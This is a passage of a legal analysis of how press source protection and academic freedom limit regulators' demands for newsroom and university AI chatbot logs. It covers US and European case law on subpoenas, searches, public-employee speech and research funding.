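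The Supreme Court ordered the companies to comply. Justice Wiley Rutledge rejected the press-freedom argument in a few lines, relying on the Associated Press cases. He also rejected the argument from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, noting that nobody had searched anything. The administrator didn't need evidence of a violation before demanding records, as long as Congress had authorised the inquiry, the records were relevant and the demand wasn't too broad. Justice Frank Murphy, the only dissenter, distrusted subpoenas that administrators could issue without a judge.

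*Oklahoma Press* would support a demand for the audit logs of an AI hiring tool. It is a weak precedent for demanding to read a reporter's prompts, because it concerned payroll records, which don't identify confidential sources. The newspaper companies in that case could also make the administrator persuade a court before they handed anything over.

The Court considered reporters' confidential material in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Paul Branzburg of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* had watched two young men make hashish and promised not to identify them. Two other reporters had covered the Black Panthers from the inside. Grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring criminal charges, summoned all three. The Court held, five to four, that reporters have to answer a grand jury's questions about crimes like anybody else. Justice Byron White doubted that the ruling would stop many sources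 from talking to reporters, and he didn't want judges to decide who counted as a journalist.

Justice Lewis Powell, who supplied the fifth vote, narrowed the ruling in a separate opinion. He wrote that courts should balance the interests case by case and protect a reporter whose evidence has only a remote connection to the inquiry. Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, would have required the government to show that the reporter probably had clearly relevant information, that the government couldn't get the information elsewhere, and that its need was compelling. Many lower courts have since combined the two approaches to give reporters a qualified privilege, and most states have shield laws that protect sources.

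A search is worse for a newsroom than a subpoena, because the officers decide what to read. In April 1971 demonstrators occupied offices at Stanford University's hospital, and nine police officers were injured when the police moved in. The student newspaper, the *Stanford Daily*, printed photographs of the clash. Police got a warrant and searched its darkrooms, filing cabinets, desks and wastepaper baskets for more pictures, but found only those it had already published. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for the police by five votes to three. Justice White held that officers with a proper warrant may search people not suspected of a crime, including newspapers, if judges apply the warrant rules with particular care. Justice Stewart wrote in dissent that a subpoena would have let the paper find the photographs itself, without strangers reading everything else.

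Congress largely adopted Stewart's position in the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which forbids officers investigating a crime to search for or seize material that a person holds for publication. They normally need a subpoena instead. Officers may still search when the journalist is the suspect, with some limits, or when they must act at once to prevent death or serious injury.

The 1980 Act fits AI records badly. It applies to criminal investigations, so it probably doesn't stop a civil inspector. It also protects people who intend to publish, and a chatbot company that stores a reporter's prompts may not qualify. Yet a demand for those prompts may go to the company instead of the newspaper. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers.

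*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more useful for inspections outside criminal cases. The city required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to police on demand, and it made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the on-demand inspections 5–4 because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. A law that let inspectors enforcing AI rules read a newsroom's logs on the spot would have the same defect.

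### Source protection in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights protects sources more firmly than *Branzburg* does. In 1989 a source telephoned William Goodwin, a trainee at the British magazine *The Engineer*, with figures about a company's financial difficulties, apparently taken from a missing copy of a confidential business plan. The company obtained an injunction against publication and then an order for Goodwin's notes to identify the source. He refused, and a court fined him £5,000.

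In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to seven that ordering a journalist to reveal his source violated his freedom of expression. A state may force a journalist to reveal a source only for "an overriding requirement in the public interest". An injunction had already stopped publication of the company's leaked figures, and the company's wish to identify a disloyal employee was not enough to justify the order. The dissenters thought the British courts had balanced the interests properly.

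*Sanoma Uitgevers v. Netherlands* (2010) concerned who decides whether journalists must hand over material, and at what point. Journalists from a Dutch car magazine photographed an illegal street race after promising the participants anonymity. Police thought a car at the race had been the getaway car in raids on cash machines, so a prosecutor demanded the photographs. He had the editor-in-chief arrested and held for several hours, and threatened to search the offices. An investigating judge gave his opinion by telephone but had no legal power to decide the matter. The company handed over a CD-ROM of the photographs under protest.

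A chamber of the Strasbourg court accepted this by four votes to three, but the 17 judges of the Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation. Dutch law lacked the necessary procedure, so they didn't need to consider whether the raids were serious enough to justify the demand. Before an authority gets such material, a judge or another independent and impartial body must be able to refuse the demand or narrow it. A prosecutor doesn't qualify, because prosecutors are a party to the case. If the matter is urgent, somebody independent must at least separate the material that could identify sources before the investigators use any of it. Review afterwards is too late, because the investigators may already know who the sources are.

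A search is even harder to justify. In *Roemen and Schmit v. Luxembourg* (2003), the court treated a search of a journalist's home and office as more drastic than an order to name his source, because the officers had access to all his papers. This reasoning is a serious objection to unannounced visits under the market surveillance regulation.

Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act turned much of this case law into EU legislation. Member states may not make media service providers or their editorial staff disclose information that could identify a source. They also may not demand it from people who might have it because of a regular or professional relationship with a provider or its staff, a description that may well cover a chatbot company. Any exception must have a basis in law, be justified by an overriding reason of public interest in the particular case, and be proportionate. A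 judge or another independent authority must approve it in advance, or promptly afterwards in exceptional and urgent cases.

Article 4 therefore fills the gap that the market surveillance regulation leaves, because a state that lets its inspectors act alone must still provide a judge when a demand could expose a source. The ban on compelled disclosure applies whatever the official's motive, but the ban on inspections and searches covers only those carried out "for the purpose of" obtaining information about sources. An inspector who sees a source's name while checking labels could argue that he wasn't looking for it. *Sanoma* is the better answer to that argument, since the danger to the source is the same.

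### Sweden's argument about inspectors

The Swedish inquiry on the AI Act noted that these powers could conflict with the country's media laws, and proposed an exemption for databases that those laws protect, such as newspapers' websites. Inspectors would not be able to use their powers under Article 14(4)(k) to remove content from these databases, attach warnings or block access, but they would keep all their other powers.

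In its response of 20 February, *Yttrande över betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the media authority Mediemyndigheten supports the exemption but rejects the rest of the proposal. The authority argues that the inquiry should have analysed the questions that inspections and demands for information raise about source protection and the constitutional ban on tracing sources. The objection is sound, because the inquiry protected what a newspaper has published but left its unpublished material open to inspection, and that material could identify the people at risk. The Swedish bar association, Advokatsamfundet, found a similar gap for AI systems that contain lawyers' confidential information about clients.

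In the inquiry's defence, Article 14(4) sets a minimum, so Sweden can't simply delete powers that EU law tells it to grant. Even the exemption for published content is open to challenge on this ground. But Article 14(3) allows Sweden to make its inspectors apply to a court for approval, and the Media Freedom Act requires it to do so where sources are at risk. Court approval wouldn't fully satisfy the Freedom of the Press Act, which forbids most inquiries into sources whoever approves them, but it would be much better than letting an inspector decide.

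Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026), a government decision of 4 June, assigned supervision of the labelling duties to the telecoms regulator, PTS, despite objections from publishers and journalists. It also makes PTS responsible for high-risk systems in education, so one Swedish regulator would deal with both newspapers and university departments. The decision contains nothing on how far inspectors may go in a newsroom. The assignment ends on 31 December 2026, and Hannasdotter (2026), in *2 december*, reported on 1 December that the end date had not changed.

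Germany is dealing with the problem by changing who inspects the media. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, objected when a draft federal law put the federal network regulator in charge of supervising AI. It argued that EU law requires media supervision to be independent of governments. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, the federal law now has an opening clause for media, which the states had pressed for. The states' draft treaty would put the state media authorities in charge instead, which a paper from the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag describes as a deliberate exception to keep media supervision at a distance from government. An independent authority is less likely to use inspections to find a minister's critics, but showing it records that identify an anonymous source would still break the newspaper's promise of confidentiality.

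In Sweden, anyone can generally request documents that a public body has received unless a secrecy rule applies, so if PTS copied a reporter's logs, somebody could request them. The inquiry proposed secrecy for supervisory work under the AI Act, but Journalistförbundet, the journalists' union, calls one blanket rule for all of it disproportionate in its response, *Remiss av betänkandet SOU 2025:101* (2026). Tidningsutgivarna also wants full insight into how an authority judges the media. Both have good reasons to distrust secret supervision, but newsrooms would need secrecy for anything an inspector took from them. Parliament could make the authority's reasoning public while keeping the newsroom's material secret.

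### Tenure files and research data

Universities have asked courts for a similar protection and mostly failed. In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania refused tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor in its business school, and she complained of discrimination based on race, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of workplace discrimination, subpoenaed her file and those of five male colleagues. The university withheld the confidential letters from reviewers and the records of committee discussions. It argued that reviewers would be less candid if they expected the government to read their letters, and that the quality of its faculty would suffer.

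In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the university to disclose tenure review files. Justice Harry Blackmun noted that Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities in 1972 without creating a privilege for such files. He considered the burden on academic freedom remote and speculative, because the EEOC wasn't telling the university whom to appoint or what to teach. The Court did not decide whether the university could black out reviewers' names, because the appeals court had sent that question back to the trial court.

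American courts have been more careful with research than with tenure files, which concern employment. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), the company wanted two professors' notes and tapes of interviews with people at Netscape, its rival, for its antitrust defence. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, refused to make the professors hand them over. It reasoned that scholars who gather information for publication are in much the same position as journalists, and that Microsoft could question the Netscape people directly.

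The same court gave researchers less protection when the request concerned a murder. Boston College had recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, some of whom understood that their interviews would stay secret until they died. British authorities, through the American government, sought interviews related to the 1972 killing of Jean McConville. In 2012 the First Circuit relied on *Branzburg* to reject the researchers' claim. But in 2013, after the trial judge had read the material in private, the appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11 because the others weren't relevant enough.

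The leading European case is harder on researchers. Christopher Gillberg, a professor at the University of Gothenburg, had led a long study of children with attention disorders and promised the families confidentiality. A sociologist and a paediatrician asked to see the data. Swedish courts ruled that the university had to give them access, on conditions meant to protect the families. Gillberg refused to cooperate, and colleagues destroyed the files in May 2004. A court convicted him of misuse of office and gave him a suspended sentence and a fine.

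In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), Gillberg argued before the Grand Chamber that Article 10 includes a right not to share information. The judges unanimously held that Article 10 didn't cover his refusal to share the data. They reasoned that the data belonged to the university, whereas a journalist's information generally belongs to the journalist or her employer. They also found that a right to withhold the data would have defeated the rights of the people who had asked to see them.

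*Gillberg* makes it hard for a professor to resist when her university is willing to hand over the logs. But it doesn't let a government read any research file it likes. Other researchers had asked for the files, courts had already weighed the families' privacy and set conditions, and Gillberg was defying a final judgment as a public employee. The Grand Chamber also left open whether Article 10 might protect silence in other circumstances.

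### Six months of logs

Suppose a regulator hears that the newspaper has printed eight AI-written council reports without labels. The regulator's inspector asks for six months of the reporter's chatbot logs, a total of 400 conversations. In 25 of them, she had pasted notes from a planning office clerk who was leaking documents.

Most of the inspector's demand fails even without a constitutional argument. The logs show what the model drafted, but the editorial exception depends on what an editor did with the draft. The inspector can ask for the eight articles, their edit histories, the responsible editor's name and an explanation of how she checked them. Conversations about anything else are neither relevant nor strictly necessary.

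If he insists, the newspaper can invoke Article 4, and he has to go to a judge. He would probably lose, because *Goodwin* sets a high standard and a missing label is minor compared with the cash-machine raids in *Sanoma*. If the judge thinks a few conversations matter, the safeguards in the table apply.

| Safeguard | Reporter's logs in Europe | Reporter's logs in the United States | Research logs in Europe | Research logs in the United States |
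|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or similar body decides before disclosure | Yes, under *Sanoma* and Article 4 | Yes, if the newspaper contests the subpoena | No general rule, and *Gillberg* doesn't supply one | Yes, if the university contests the subpoena |
| Redaction | Yes, for anything that could identify a source, unless an overriding interest justifies disclosure | Depends on shield laws and the judge | Data-protection law may require it for participants | Open after *University of Pennsylvania* |
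| Independent custodian | Needed in urgent cases if no judge has ruled yet | Optional, and a judge can read the logs in private | Optional | Optional, as with the judge in the Boston College case |

Even with the clerk's name deleted, a note that somebody "handles parking appeals and was at Tuesday's site visit" identifies her to everyone in the building. The newspaper should therefore make the first redactions, since only the reporter knows which details are dangerous. A custodian whom both sides trust, perhaps a retired judge, could hold a sealed original and check that the newspaper hasn't removed evidence against itself. The inspector's own colleague would be unsuitable for the same reason as the Dutch prosecutor.

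If New York's attorney general subpoenaed the logs under the FAIR News Act, the newspaper could rely on the state's shield law, which protects confidential sources outright, so the clerk would be reasonably safe. Reporters in states with weaker laws would depend on how their judges interpret *Branzburg*.

The inspector next visits the university, where the admissions logs are an easy case once the duty applies, because applicants can't find out whether the ranking was fair unless someone outside the department can check it. As with the tenure files, the university is making decisions about people under a law that also binds other institutions. It should give the inspector the logs with applicants' names replaced by codes, and provide the names only if the inspector needs to contact someone.

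Suppose instead that researchers in a laboratory interview drug users about overdoses and use the same chatbot to sort the transcripts. This use probably isn't high-risk, and nobody publishes the sorted transcripts, so the laboratory may have no duty that the inspector could enforce. If the group has put an unlabelled AI-written summary of its findings online, he has a reason to ask who checked the summary, but not to read the interviews.

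If he demands them anyway, the researchers can't rely on Article 4 of the Media Freedom Act, because a laboratory ordinarily isn't a media service provider. Their best arguments concern the participants' health data, which the GDPR and the right to privacy strongly protect. The university can also insist on the strict-necessity rule in Article 78 and offer coded extracts. An American laboratory may be better protected than a newspaper, because health research funded by the National Institutes of Health automatically receives a certificate of confidentiality, a statutory protection that bars researchers from revealing participants' identities in legal proceedings without their consent. No federal statute gives reporters an equivalent protection.

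Certificates protect participants, not the researchers' ideas. If the logs also contain an unpublished hypothesis, the AI Act requires European authorities to keep it confidential, but only once they have it. *Gillberg* gives the researchers little help, and the university would have to rely on academic freedom under Article 13 of the Charter, which no court has yet applied to an inspector's request for research notes. The group's safest course is to keep its ideas out of the chat history it uses for transcripts, so that a lawful request for the transcripts doesn't also expose the ideas.

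## Who can claim academic freedom in American courts

American judges have praised academic freedom since the 1950s, but they still disagree about whether it belongs to the professor, the university or both. The University of Pennsylvania lost its case over tenure files partly because the government wasn't telling it whom to appoint or what to teach. A state that decides which AI tools professors may use for teaching and research interferes more directly, and professors would invoke academic freedom to object.

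### The professor or the university

In 1954 Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist, gave a guest lecture at the University of New Hampshire. The state's attorney general, whom the legislature had told to look for subversives, asked him what he had said. Sweezy refused to answer, and a court held him in contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), but the six justices who voted for him gave two reasons. Chief Justice Earl Warren and three colleagues praised free universities but ruled on the narrower ground that the legislature hadn't clearly authorised the questions. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by one colleague, relied on academic freedom itself. He listed "the four essential freedoms of a university", the freedoms to decide on academic grounds who may teach, what to teach, how to teach it and whom to admit.

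In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), teachers at New York's state university in Buffalo had refused to certify that they weren't Communists. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the state's rules against "subversive" teachers, mainly because the rules were too vague. Justice William Brennan called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment", which doesn't tolerate laws that "cast a pall of orthodoxy over the classroom."

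The state was the opponent in both cases, so the Court could protect professors and universities together. Two commentators quoted in *Academic Freedom of Professors and Institutions*, by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a faculty organisation, find that most cases since the early 1970s have instead set professors against their own institutions. Both sides can then claim the same freedom. If a dean forbids a lecturer to use a chatbot in her seminar, the lecturer can claim the right to decide how she teaches, and the university can cite Frankfurter's list to claim that right for itself.

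The clearest ruling against professors is Judge William Wilkins's opinion in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000). Virginia barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on computers the state owned or leased, unless an agency head approved it in writing for a genuine research project. The public could ask to see the approvals. Six professors at public colleges sued. None had asked for approval, and the record showed no case in which the state had refused it.

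The full Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia as well as Maryland, upheld the law by eight votes to four. Wilkins reasoned that a professor who does her job on a state computer is acting as an employee, so the state can direct her. If the Constitution gives academic freedom any protection beyond the speech rights everyone has, he wrote, the right "inheres in the University, not in individual professors." He read Frankfurter's opinion and *Keyishian* as protecting institutions, and noted that the Supreme Court had never struck down a state rule for violating academic freedom.

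Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who later wrote the *McManus* opinion, agreed only with the result. He thought that the First Amendment should protect research on the internet, but he voted to uphold the law because universities would decide on permission through their usual governance. Judge Michael Luttig, who joined Wilkins, objected that Wilkinson's approach would give professors a right that other public employees lack.

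The AAUP responds that at least six other federal appeals courts have recognised the individual professor's right, and that two of them have extended it to research. Wilkins's position also has a practical weakness. If the right belongs only to the university, nobody may be able to enforce it against the legislature, because courts generally don't let a state agency sue its own state for violating constitutional rights, and a public university is usually a state agency.

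### What professors say as state employees

*Urofsky* relied on the general law of public employees' speech. The main case had been *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to the local paper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher and told courts to weigh an employee's interest in commenting on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service.

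*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed that protection from much of what public employees say at work. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo disputing the accuracy of the sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant, and said that his superiors punished him for it. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

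In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Teaching and writing are a professor's official duties, so the rule, taken literally, would let a state university discipline her for any lecture or article. Justice David Souter raised this danger in dissent. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that the Court wasn't deciding whether the same analysis would apply to "speech related to scholarship or teaching."

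Most appeals courts that have since faced the question have refused to apply *Garcetti* to teaching and academic writing. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, joined the Second, Fourth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth. Slides from Florida State University also list the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, among them.

Professors still have to show that what they said was teaching or scholarship. In *Demers v. Austin* (2014), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a journalism professor's pamphlet on reorganising his school qualified, because the plan concerned what the school would teach. FIRE's *Another federal appeals court backs academic free speech for public employees* reports that the Seventh Circuit protected a law professor in *Kilborn v. Amiridis* (2025). The University of Illinois Chicago had suspended him over an exam question on employment discrimination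 that contained a redacted racial slur.

The Ninth Circuit extended this to a syllabus in *Reges v. Cauce* (2025). Stuart Reges, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had included a parody of the university's statement on Indigenous land in his syllabus. The university argued that syllabuses were its own speech because it required them. According to LCW's *Professor's Parody Was Protected Academic Speech*, the court disagreed because faculty largely control their content. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, as Owens (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Won't Revisit Wash. Professor Free Speech Ruling*.

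Professors have less protection when they complain about how their university is run. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Loss for Academic Freedom in the Fourth Circuit* describes *Porter v. Board of Trustees of North Carolina State University* (2023), in which the court ruled two to one against a tenured statistics professor. He had lost his place in his programme after criticising it, in departmental emails and meetings, for putting social justice ahead of good scholarship. A professor who publishes an article against her university's AI policy is therefore better protected than one who makes the same points in an email to the dean.

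Professors can lose even when their teaching is protected, because courts also weigh the university's interests. In *Heim v. Daniel* (2023), a state university had passed over an economist for a permanent post because his department preferred a different kind of modelling. The Second Circuit refused to apply *Garcetti* but still ruled for the university, because a university has to be able to choose the scholarship it wants when it hires. In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), by contrast, the Sixth Circuit let a philosophy professor in Ohio sue over a written warning for refusing to use a transgender student's pronouns. He had offered to use the student's surname instead, and the court thought the university's interest in punishing him was weak at that stage of the case.

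In *Pernell v. Lamb* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit ruling, Judge Britt Grant wrote that a legislature has less claim to control teaching than a university does. The case concerned Florida's Individual Freedom Act, which forbids instruction at public universities that promotes any of eight ideas about race and sex, such as the idea that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. Professors may criticise the ideas or discuss them neutrally, but not endorse them. A university that knowingly left a violation uncorrected could lose a year's performance funding, which was at one point about $73 million for the University of South Florida.

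Florida argued that professors' lectures were the state's own speech because it paid their salaries. Its lawyers agreed in court that, on this theory, a legislature could ban negative classroom comments about a governor's administration. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the theory two to one and kept in place an order blocking enforcement of the law at public universities.

Grant reasoned that *Garcetti* is meant to let managers deal with individual employees whose speech disrupts the work, whereas Florida had banned in advance the expression of certain opinions by every professor at its public universities. The legislators who passed the ban also didn't supervise those professors. She added that academic freedom would have no force if *Garcetti* covered every lecture. She accepted that universities may still choose which courses to offer and stop a professor who strays from the subject.

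Judge Barbara Lagoa dissented. She thought Florida should win even without *Garcetti*, because earlier rulings in the circuit gave public employers control over classroom instruction. She also argued that before the twentieth century nobody believed the First Amendment gave professors free speech in class, and that Grant's approach would leave judges to decide which teaching was irrelevant or incompetent. Her last objection is fair, since Grant would ask whether a restriction is reasonably related to legitimate teaching concerns. But judges already decide similar questions in other employment cases, and Florida's theory would have left professors with no First Amendment argument against restrictions on their teaching.

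Most AI safety rules don't forbid opinions, so *Pernell* would help professors mainly if a state used such a rule to keep out models whose answers it disliked. Professors would have a weaker case against a security rule that applies to everyone.

### The Texas TikTok ban

The closest precedent is *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. In December 2022 Governor Greg Abbott ordered every state agency to ban TikTok from government-issued devices because its owner was based in China. Agency heads could make exceptions for law enforcement and "other legitimate uses". The legislature turned most of the order into a statute in 2023. The University of North Texas removed the app from its devices, stopped those devices from connecting to TikTok's servers, and barred staff from using it on university equipment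 for any reason.

Texas's partial ban on TikTok stopped some researchers from using the app they were studying. Jacqueline Vickery, who researches young people's use of social media, said she had suspended projects and stopped teaching parts of her subject, according to MediaPost's *Judge Upholds Texas's Partial TikTok Ban*. A coalition of academics, journalists and other researchers, represented by the Knight Institute, sued in July 2023. It said the ban also made it harder for professors to supervise students and review other scholars' papers. It wanted its members exempt unless Texas gave them another adequate way to use TikTok for research and teaching.

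Judge Robert Pitman first dismissed the claims against the state officials who had written the model policy, because each agency enforced its own version, and limited the case to the University of North Texas. But he accepted that the ban had injured faculty there, so the outcome depended on which legal test applied.

The coalition wanted the test for public employees' speech. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court had required a stronger justification for restricting many employees' speech in advance than for disciplining one employee afterwards. Texas wanted forum analysis, which courts use when people want to speak on government property. In a traditional public forum, such as a street or park, the state has little power to restrict speech. In a nonpublic forum, property the government hasn't opened for public debate, a restriction only has to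 be reasonable for the property's purpose and not target a viewpoint. In 1983, the Supreme Court had treated a school district's internal mail system as a nonpublic forum.

Pitman applied forum analysis. He wrote that academic freedom gets extra protection, but that this didn't determine which legal test applied, because Texas was regulating its own devices and networks. He found the ban neutral because it covered all state employees whatever their views, and reasonable because Texas feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. A state, he reasoned, doesn't have to wait for harm before it restricts a nonpublic forum. Faculty could still use TikTok on their own devices as long as they didn't connect them to state networks. Pitman distinguished Montana's law, which a federal judge had blocked 11 days earlier, because it banned TikTok for everyone.

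He dismissed the complaint without prejudice on 11 December 2023, so the coalition could have brought the claim again. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page on *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* lists the case as concluded, with no appeal. No higher court has therefore reviewed the reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Pitman's choice of forum analysis is open to criticism. As the coalition argued, that test suits outsiders who want to use government property, whereas the state hires professors to do research with its equipment. His application of the test is also open to criticism, because he judged the ban mostly against the state's security concerns, although research is one of the purposes of a university network. He also cited *Demers* and *Meriwether* as applying *Garcetti* to academic speech, when both courts had refused to. That mistake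 probably made no difference, since he had set the employee-speech cases aside.

His answer about personal devices didn't help Vickery either. She told the court that she had no computer of her own, and that the ban seemed to cover her phone because she used it for university email. Professors with a second phone and a home connection could continue some of their research, but they would have to pay for the equipment themselves and still couldn't open the app on a classroom computer.

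Texas has since extended the ban to AI. In January 2026 the governor added 26 companies and organisations to the list of technologies that state employees and devices may not use, including the AI developers Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). The state transport department's *Prohibited Technologies List* (TxDOT, 2026) also names DeepSeek. Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) applies the state list to employees, contractors and anyone else on its universities' networks. The system also bars the use of outside AI services to transcribe or summarise meetings where people discuss non-public information, unless a contract protects the data.

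A computer scientist at a Texas public university who wants to test DeepSeek's chatbot for security flaws is now in much the same position as Vickery, and under Pitman's reasoning she would probably lose. Her best argument would be that refusing her an exception is unreasonable because her research serves the ban's purpose. A university could avoid the dispute by giving her an isolated computer that holds no state data, which would meet the security concern at little cost.

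### Rules attached to research money

Governments can also regulate research by attaching rules to grants. The best-established example is ethical review. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the public learned that federal doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Under the regulations now known as the Common Rule, an institutional review board must approve federally funded research on people before it begins. The board can demand changes or reject a study, and university officials can't overrule a rejection. The rules cover some interviews and surveys as well as drug trials, and many universities have also applied them to research without federal money.

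Philip Hamburger, a law professor, argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that requiring a review board's approval for research amounts to licensing speech. A scholar needs permission before she asks people questions and writes down the answers, much as English printers once needed a licence to publish. A reporter can ask the same questions without anyone's approval. American courts are especially suspicious of such prior permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court if it wanted to stop a film. A review board has no comparable deadline and never has to go to court. Hamburger doesn't think the government can avoid the problem by paying for the research or by leaving universities to run the boards.

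Defenders of the boards reply that boards mostly regulate what researchers do to people, such as injecting them, deceiving them or storing their medical records, and not what researchers say. The government may also set terms for work it pays for. Under the regulations, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of the findings, such as effects on public policy, as a risk of the research, so a board isn't supposed to reject a study because its conclusions might be unwelcome.

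The reply is convincing for drug trials but weaker for historians recording interviews, and the government has partly conceded this. Since January 2019 the Common Rule has excluded oral history, journalism and biography that focus on particular individuals, and it exempts many surveys and interviews with adults from full review. No court has struck down the review system under the First Amendment.

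The government's power to attach conditions to its funding also has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV abroad. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the money is for from conditions that control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, the government may require ethical review of a study it funds, but it would have more trouble requiring a university to license interviews that someone else funds.

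In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard demands about its governance and academic practices, including an outside audit of the range of viewpoints in its departments. Harvard refused, and the administration froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants, according to ACE, an association of universities that supports Harvard in the litigation. The government linked the cuts to Harvard's handling of antisemitism.

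On 3 September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She found that the administration had retaliated against protected speech, imposed unconstitutional conditions and tried to coerce the university. She also found that the research that lost funding had little connection to discrimination against Jews, as Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*. The government had cut the funding without the hearing and findings required by Title VI, the civil-rights law that bars discrimination in federally funded programmes. Burroughs cancelled the freeze and the termination letters, and permanently barred the agencies from cutting Harvard's funds in retaliation for protected speech or without following Title VI (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. Department of Health*,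 2025).

The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. He conceded that Harvard could have legitimate First Amendment objections to government intrusion on its courses and curriculum. But he argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract claim for the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. He relied on an August 2025 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that separated challenges to an agency's policies from challenges to the termination of particular grants.

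Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that the university wanted an order against future retaliation, which the Court of Federal Claims couldn't give, rather than a refund. The three judges sounded sceptical, and Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that the government had made no findings and conducted no investigation. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

Harvard's faculty chapter of the AAUP sued separately and argued alongside the university, so professors and institution are together against the state, as in *Sweezy*. A government win on jurisdiction would leave Burroughs's reasoning on speech unreviewed. But if an agency cancelled a university's grants in anger, the university would then have to spend years claiming money in a court that can't order the agency to stop.

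### A register of AI tools

Suppose a state requires every professor to register each AI tool before using it for teaching or research. She must describe its purpose and the data that go into it, and record how she checked the output.

A professor at a public university would probably have to comply with the register. The state would rely on *Urofsky* and the TikTok ruling, which upheld heavier burdens than filling in a form. Virginia required professors to get written permission, and Texas banned an app outright. The professor could argue that the register forces her to speak, but employees routinely report to their employers, and an inventory of software on university machines contains no opinion.

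A professor has a stronger case against an AI register if it covers her personal laptop and private subscriptions, because she then has no way to use models outside the rule. Pitman upheld the Texas TikTok ban partly because faculty could still use the app on their own devices, and Wilkins stressed that Virginia's employees could view what they liked on computers that the state didn't own. Her case also depends on who can refuse an entry. If a faculty committee decides, Wilkinson's reasoning supports the rule. If a state official can reject a model because of its answers about race or elections, she can invoke *Pernell*, at least in the Eleventh Circuit. The university might agree with her, but she would probably have to bring the case herself.

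At a private university, the state neither employs the professor nor owns the computers, so both precedents are much weaker. She can challenge the law as any private speaker could, and the university can sue too. If the register covers every employer in the state, the university will probably have to list the tools its payroll and personnel offices use, just as the Associated Press had to obey labour law. If the register also covers research, scholars would have to describe unfinished work to the government. The lenient *Zauderer* test wouldn't fit, because a draft study isn't an advertisement. A court would probably ask why universities couldn't keep their own records and produce the relevant ones after a leak.

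The state could probably require entries in the register as a condition of its research grants, for the projects it funds at either kind of university. Requiring a university to register every professor's tools in return for one grant would conflict with the ruling on HIV funding.

A professor at a private university is worse off if the order comes from her own dean, because she has no First Amendment claim against a private employer and would have to rely on her contract. Many universities have written the AAUP's 1940 statement on academic freedom into their bylaws or faculty contracts, which may give her an enforceable promise. She would still have to show that the register restricts her research, which would be difficult unless the dean used it to refuse her a tool.

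## How European courts weigh regulation against free science

American professors often lose before a court weighs their freedom against the state's reasons, because it assigns the right to academic freedom to the university or treats the state as an employer managing its own computers. European professors are less likely to lose this way. Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law and Article 13 of the EU Charter both explicitly protect research, so courts turn quickly to whether the state has a good enough reason for its rule.

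### Research freedom in the Basic Law

Germany has the older and richer case law. The Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down German statutes, set out the basic principles in its universities judgment of 1973. Lower Saxony had given professors, junior academics, students and other staff each a share of the votes on university governing bodies, and several hundred academics challenged the law. The Court held that Article 5(3) protects any serious and methodical attempt to find the truth, and that the state must not interfere with it. Because modern research depends on public money and buildings, the state must also organise universities so that free research can take place.

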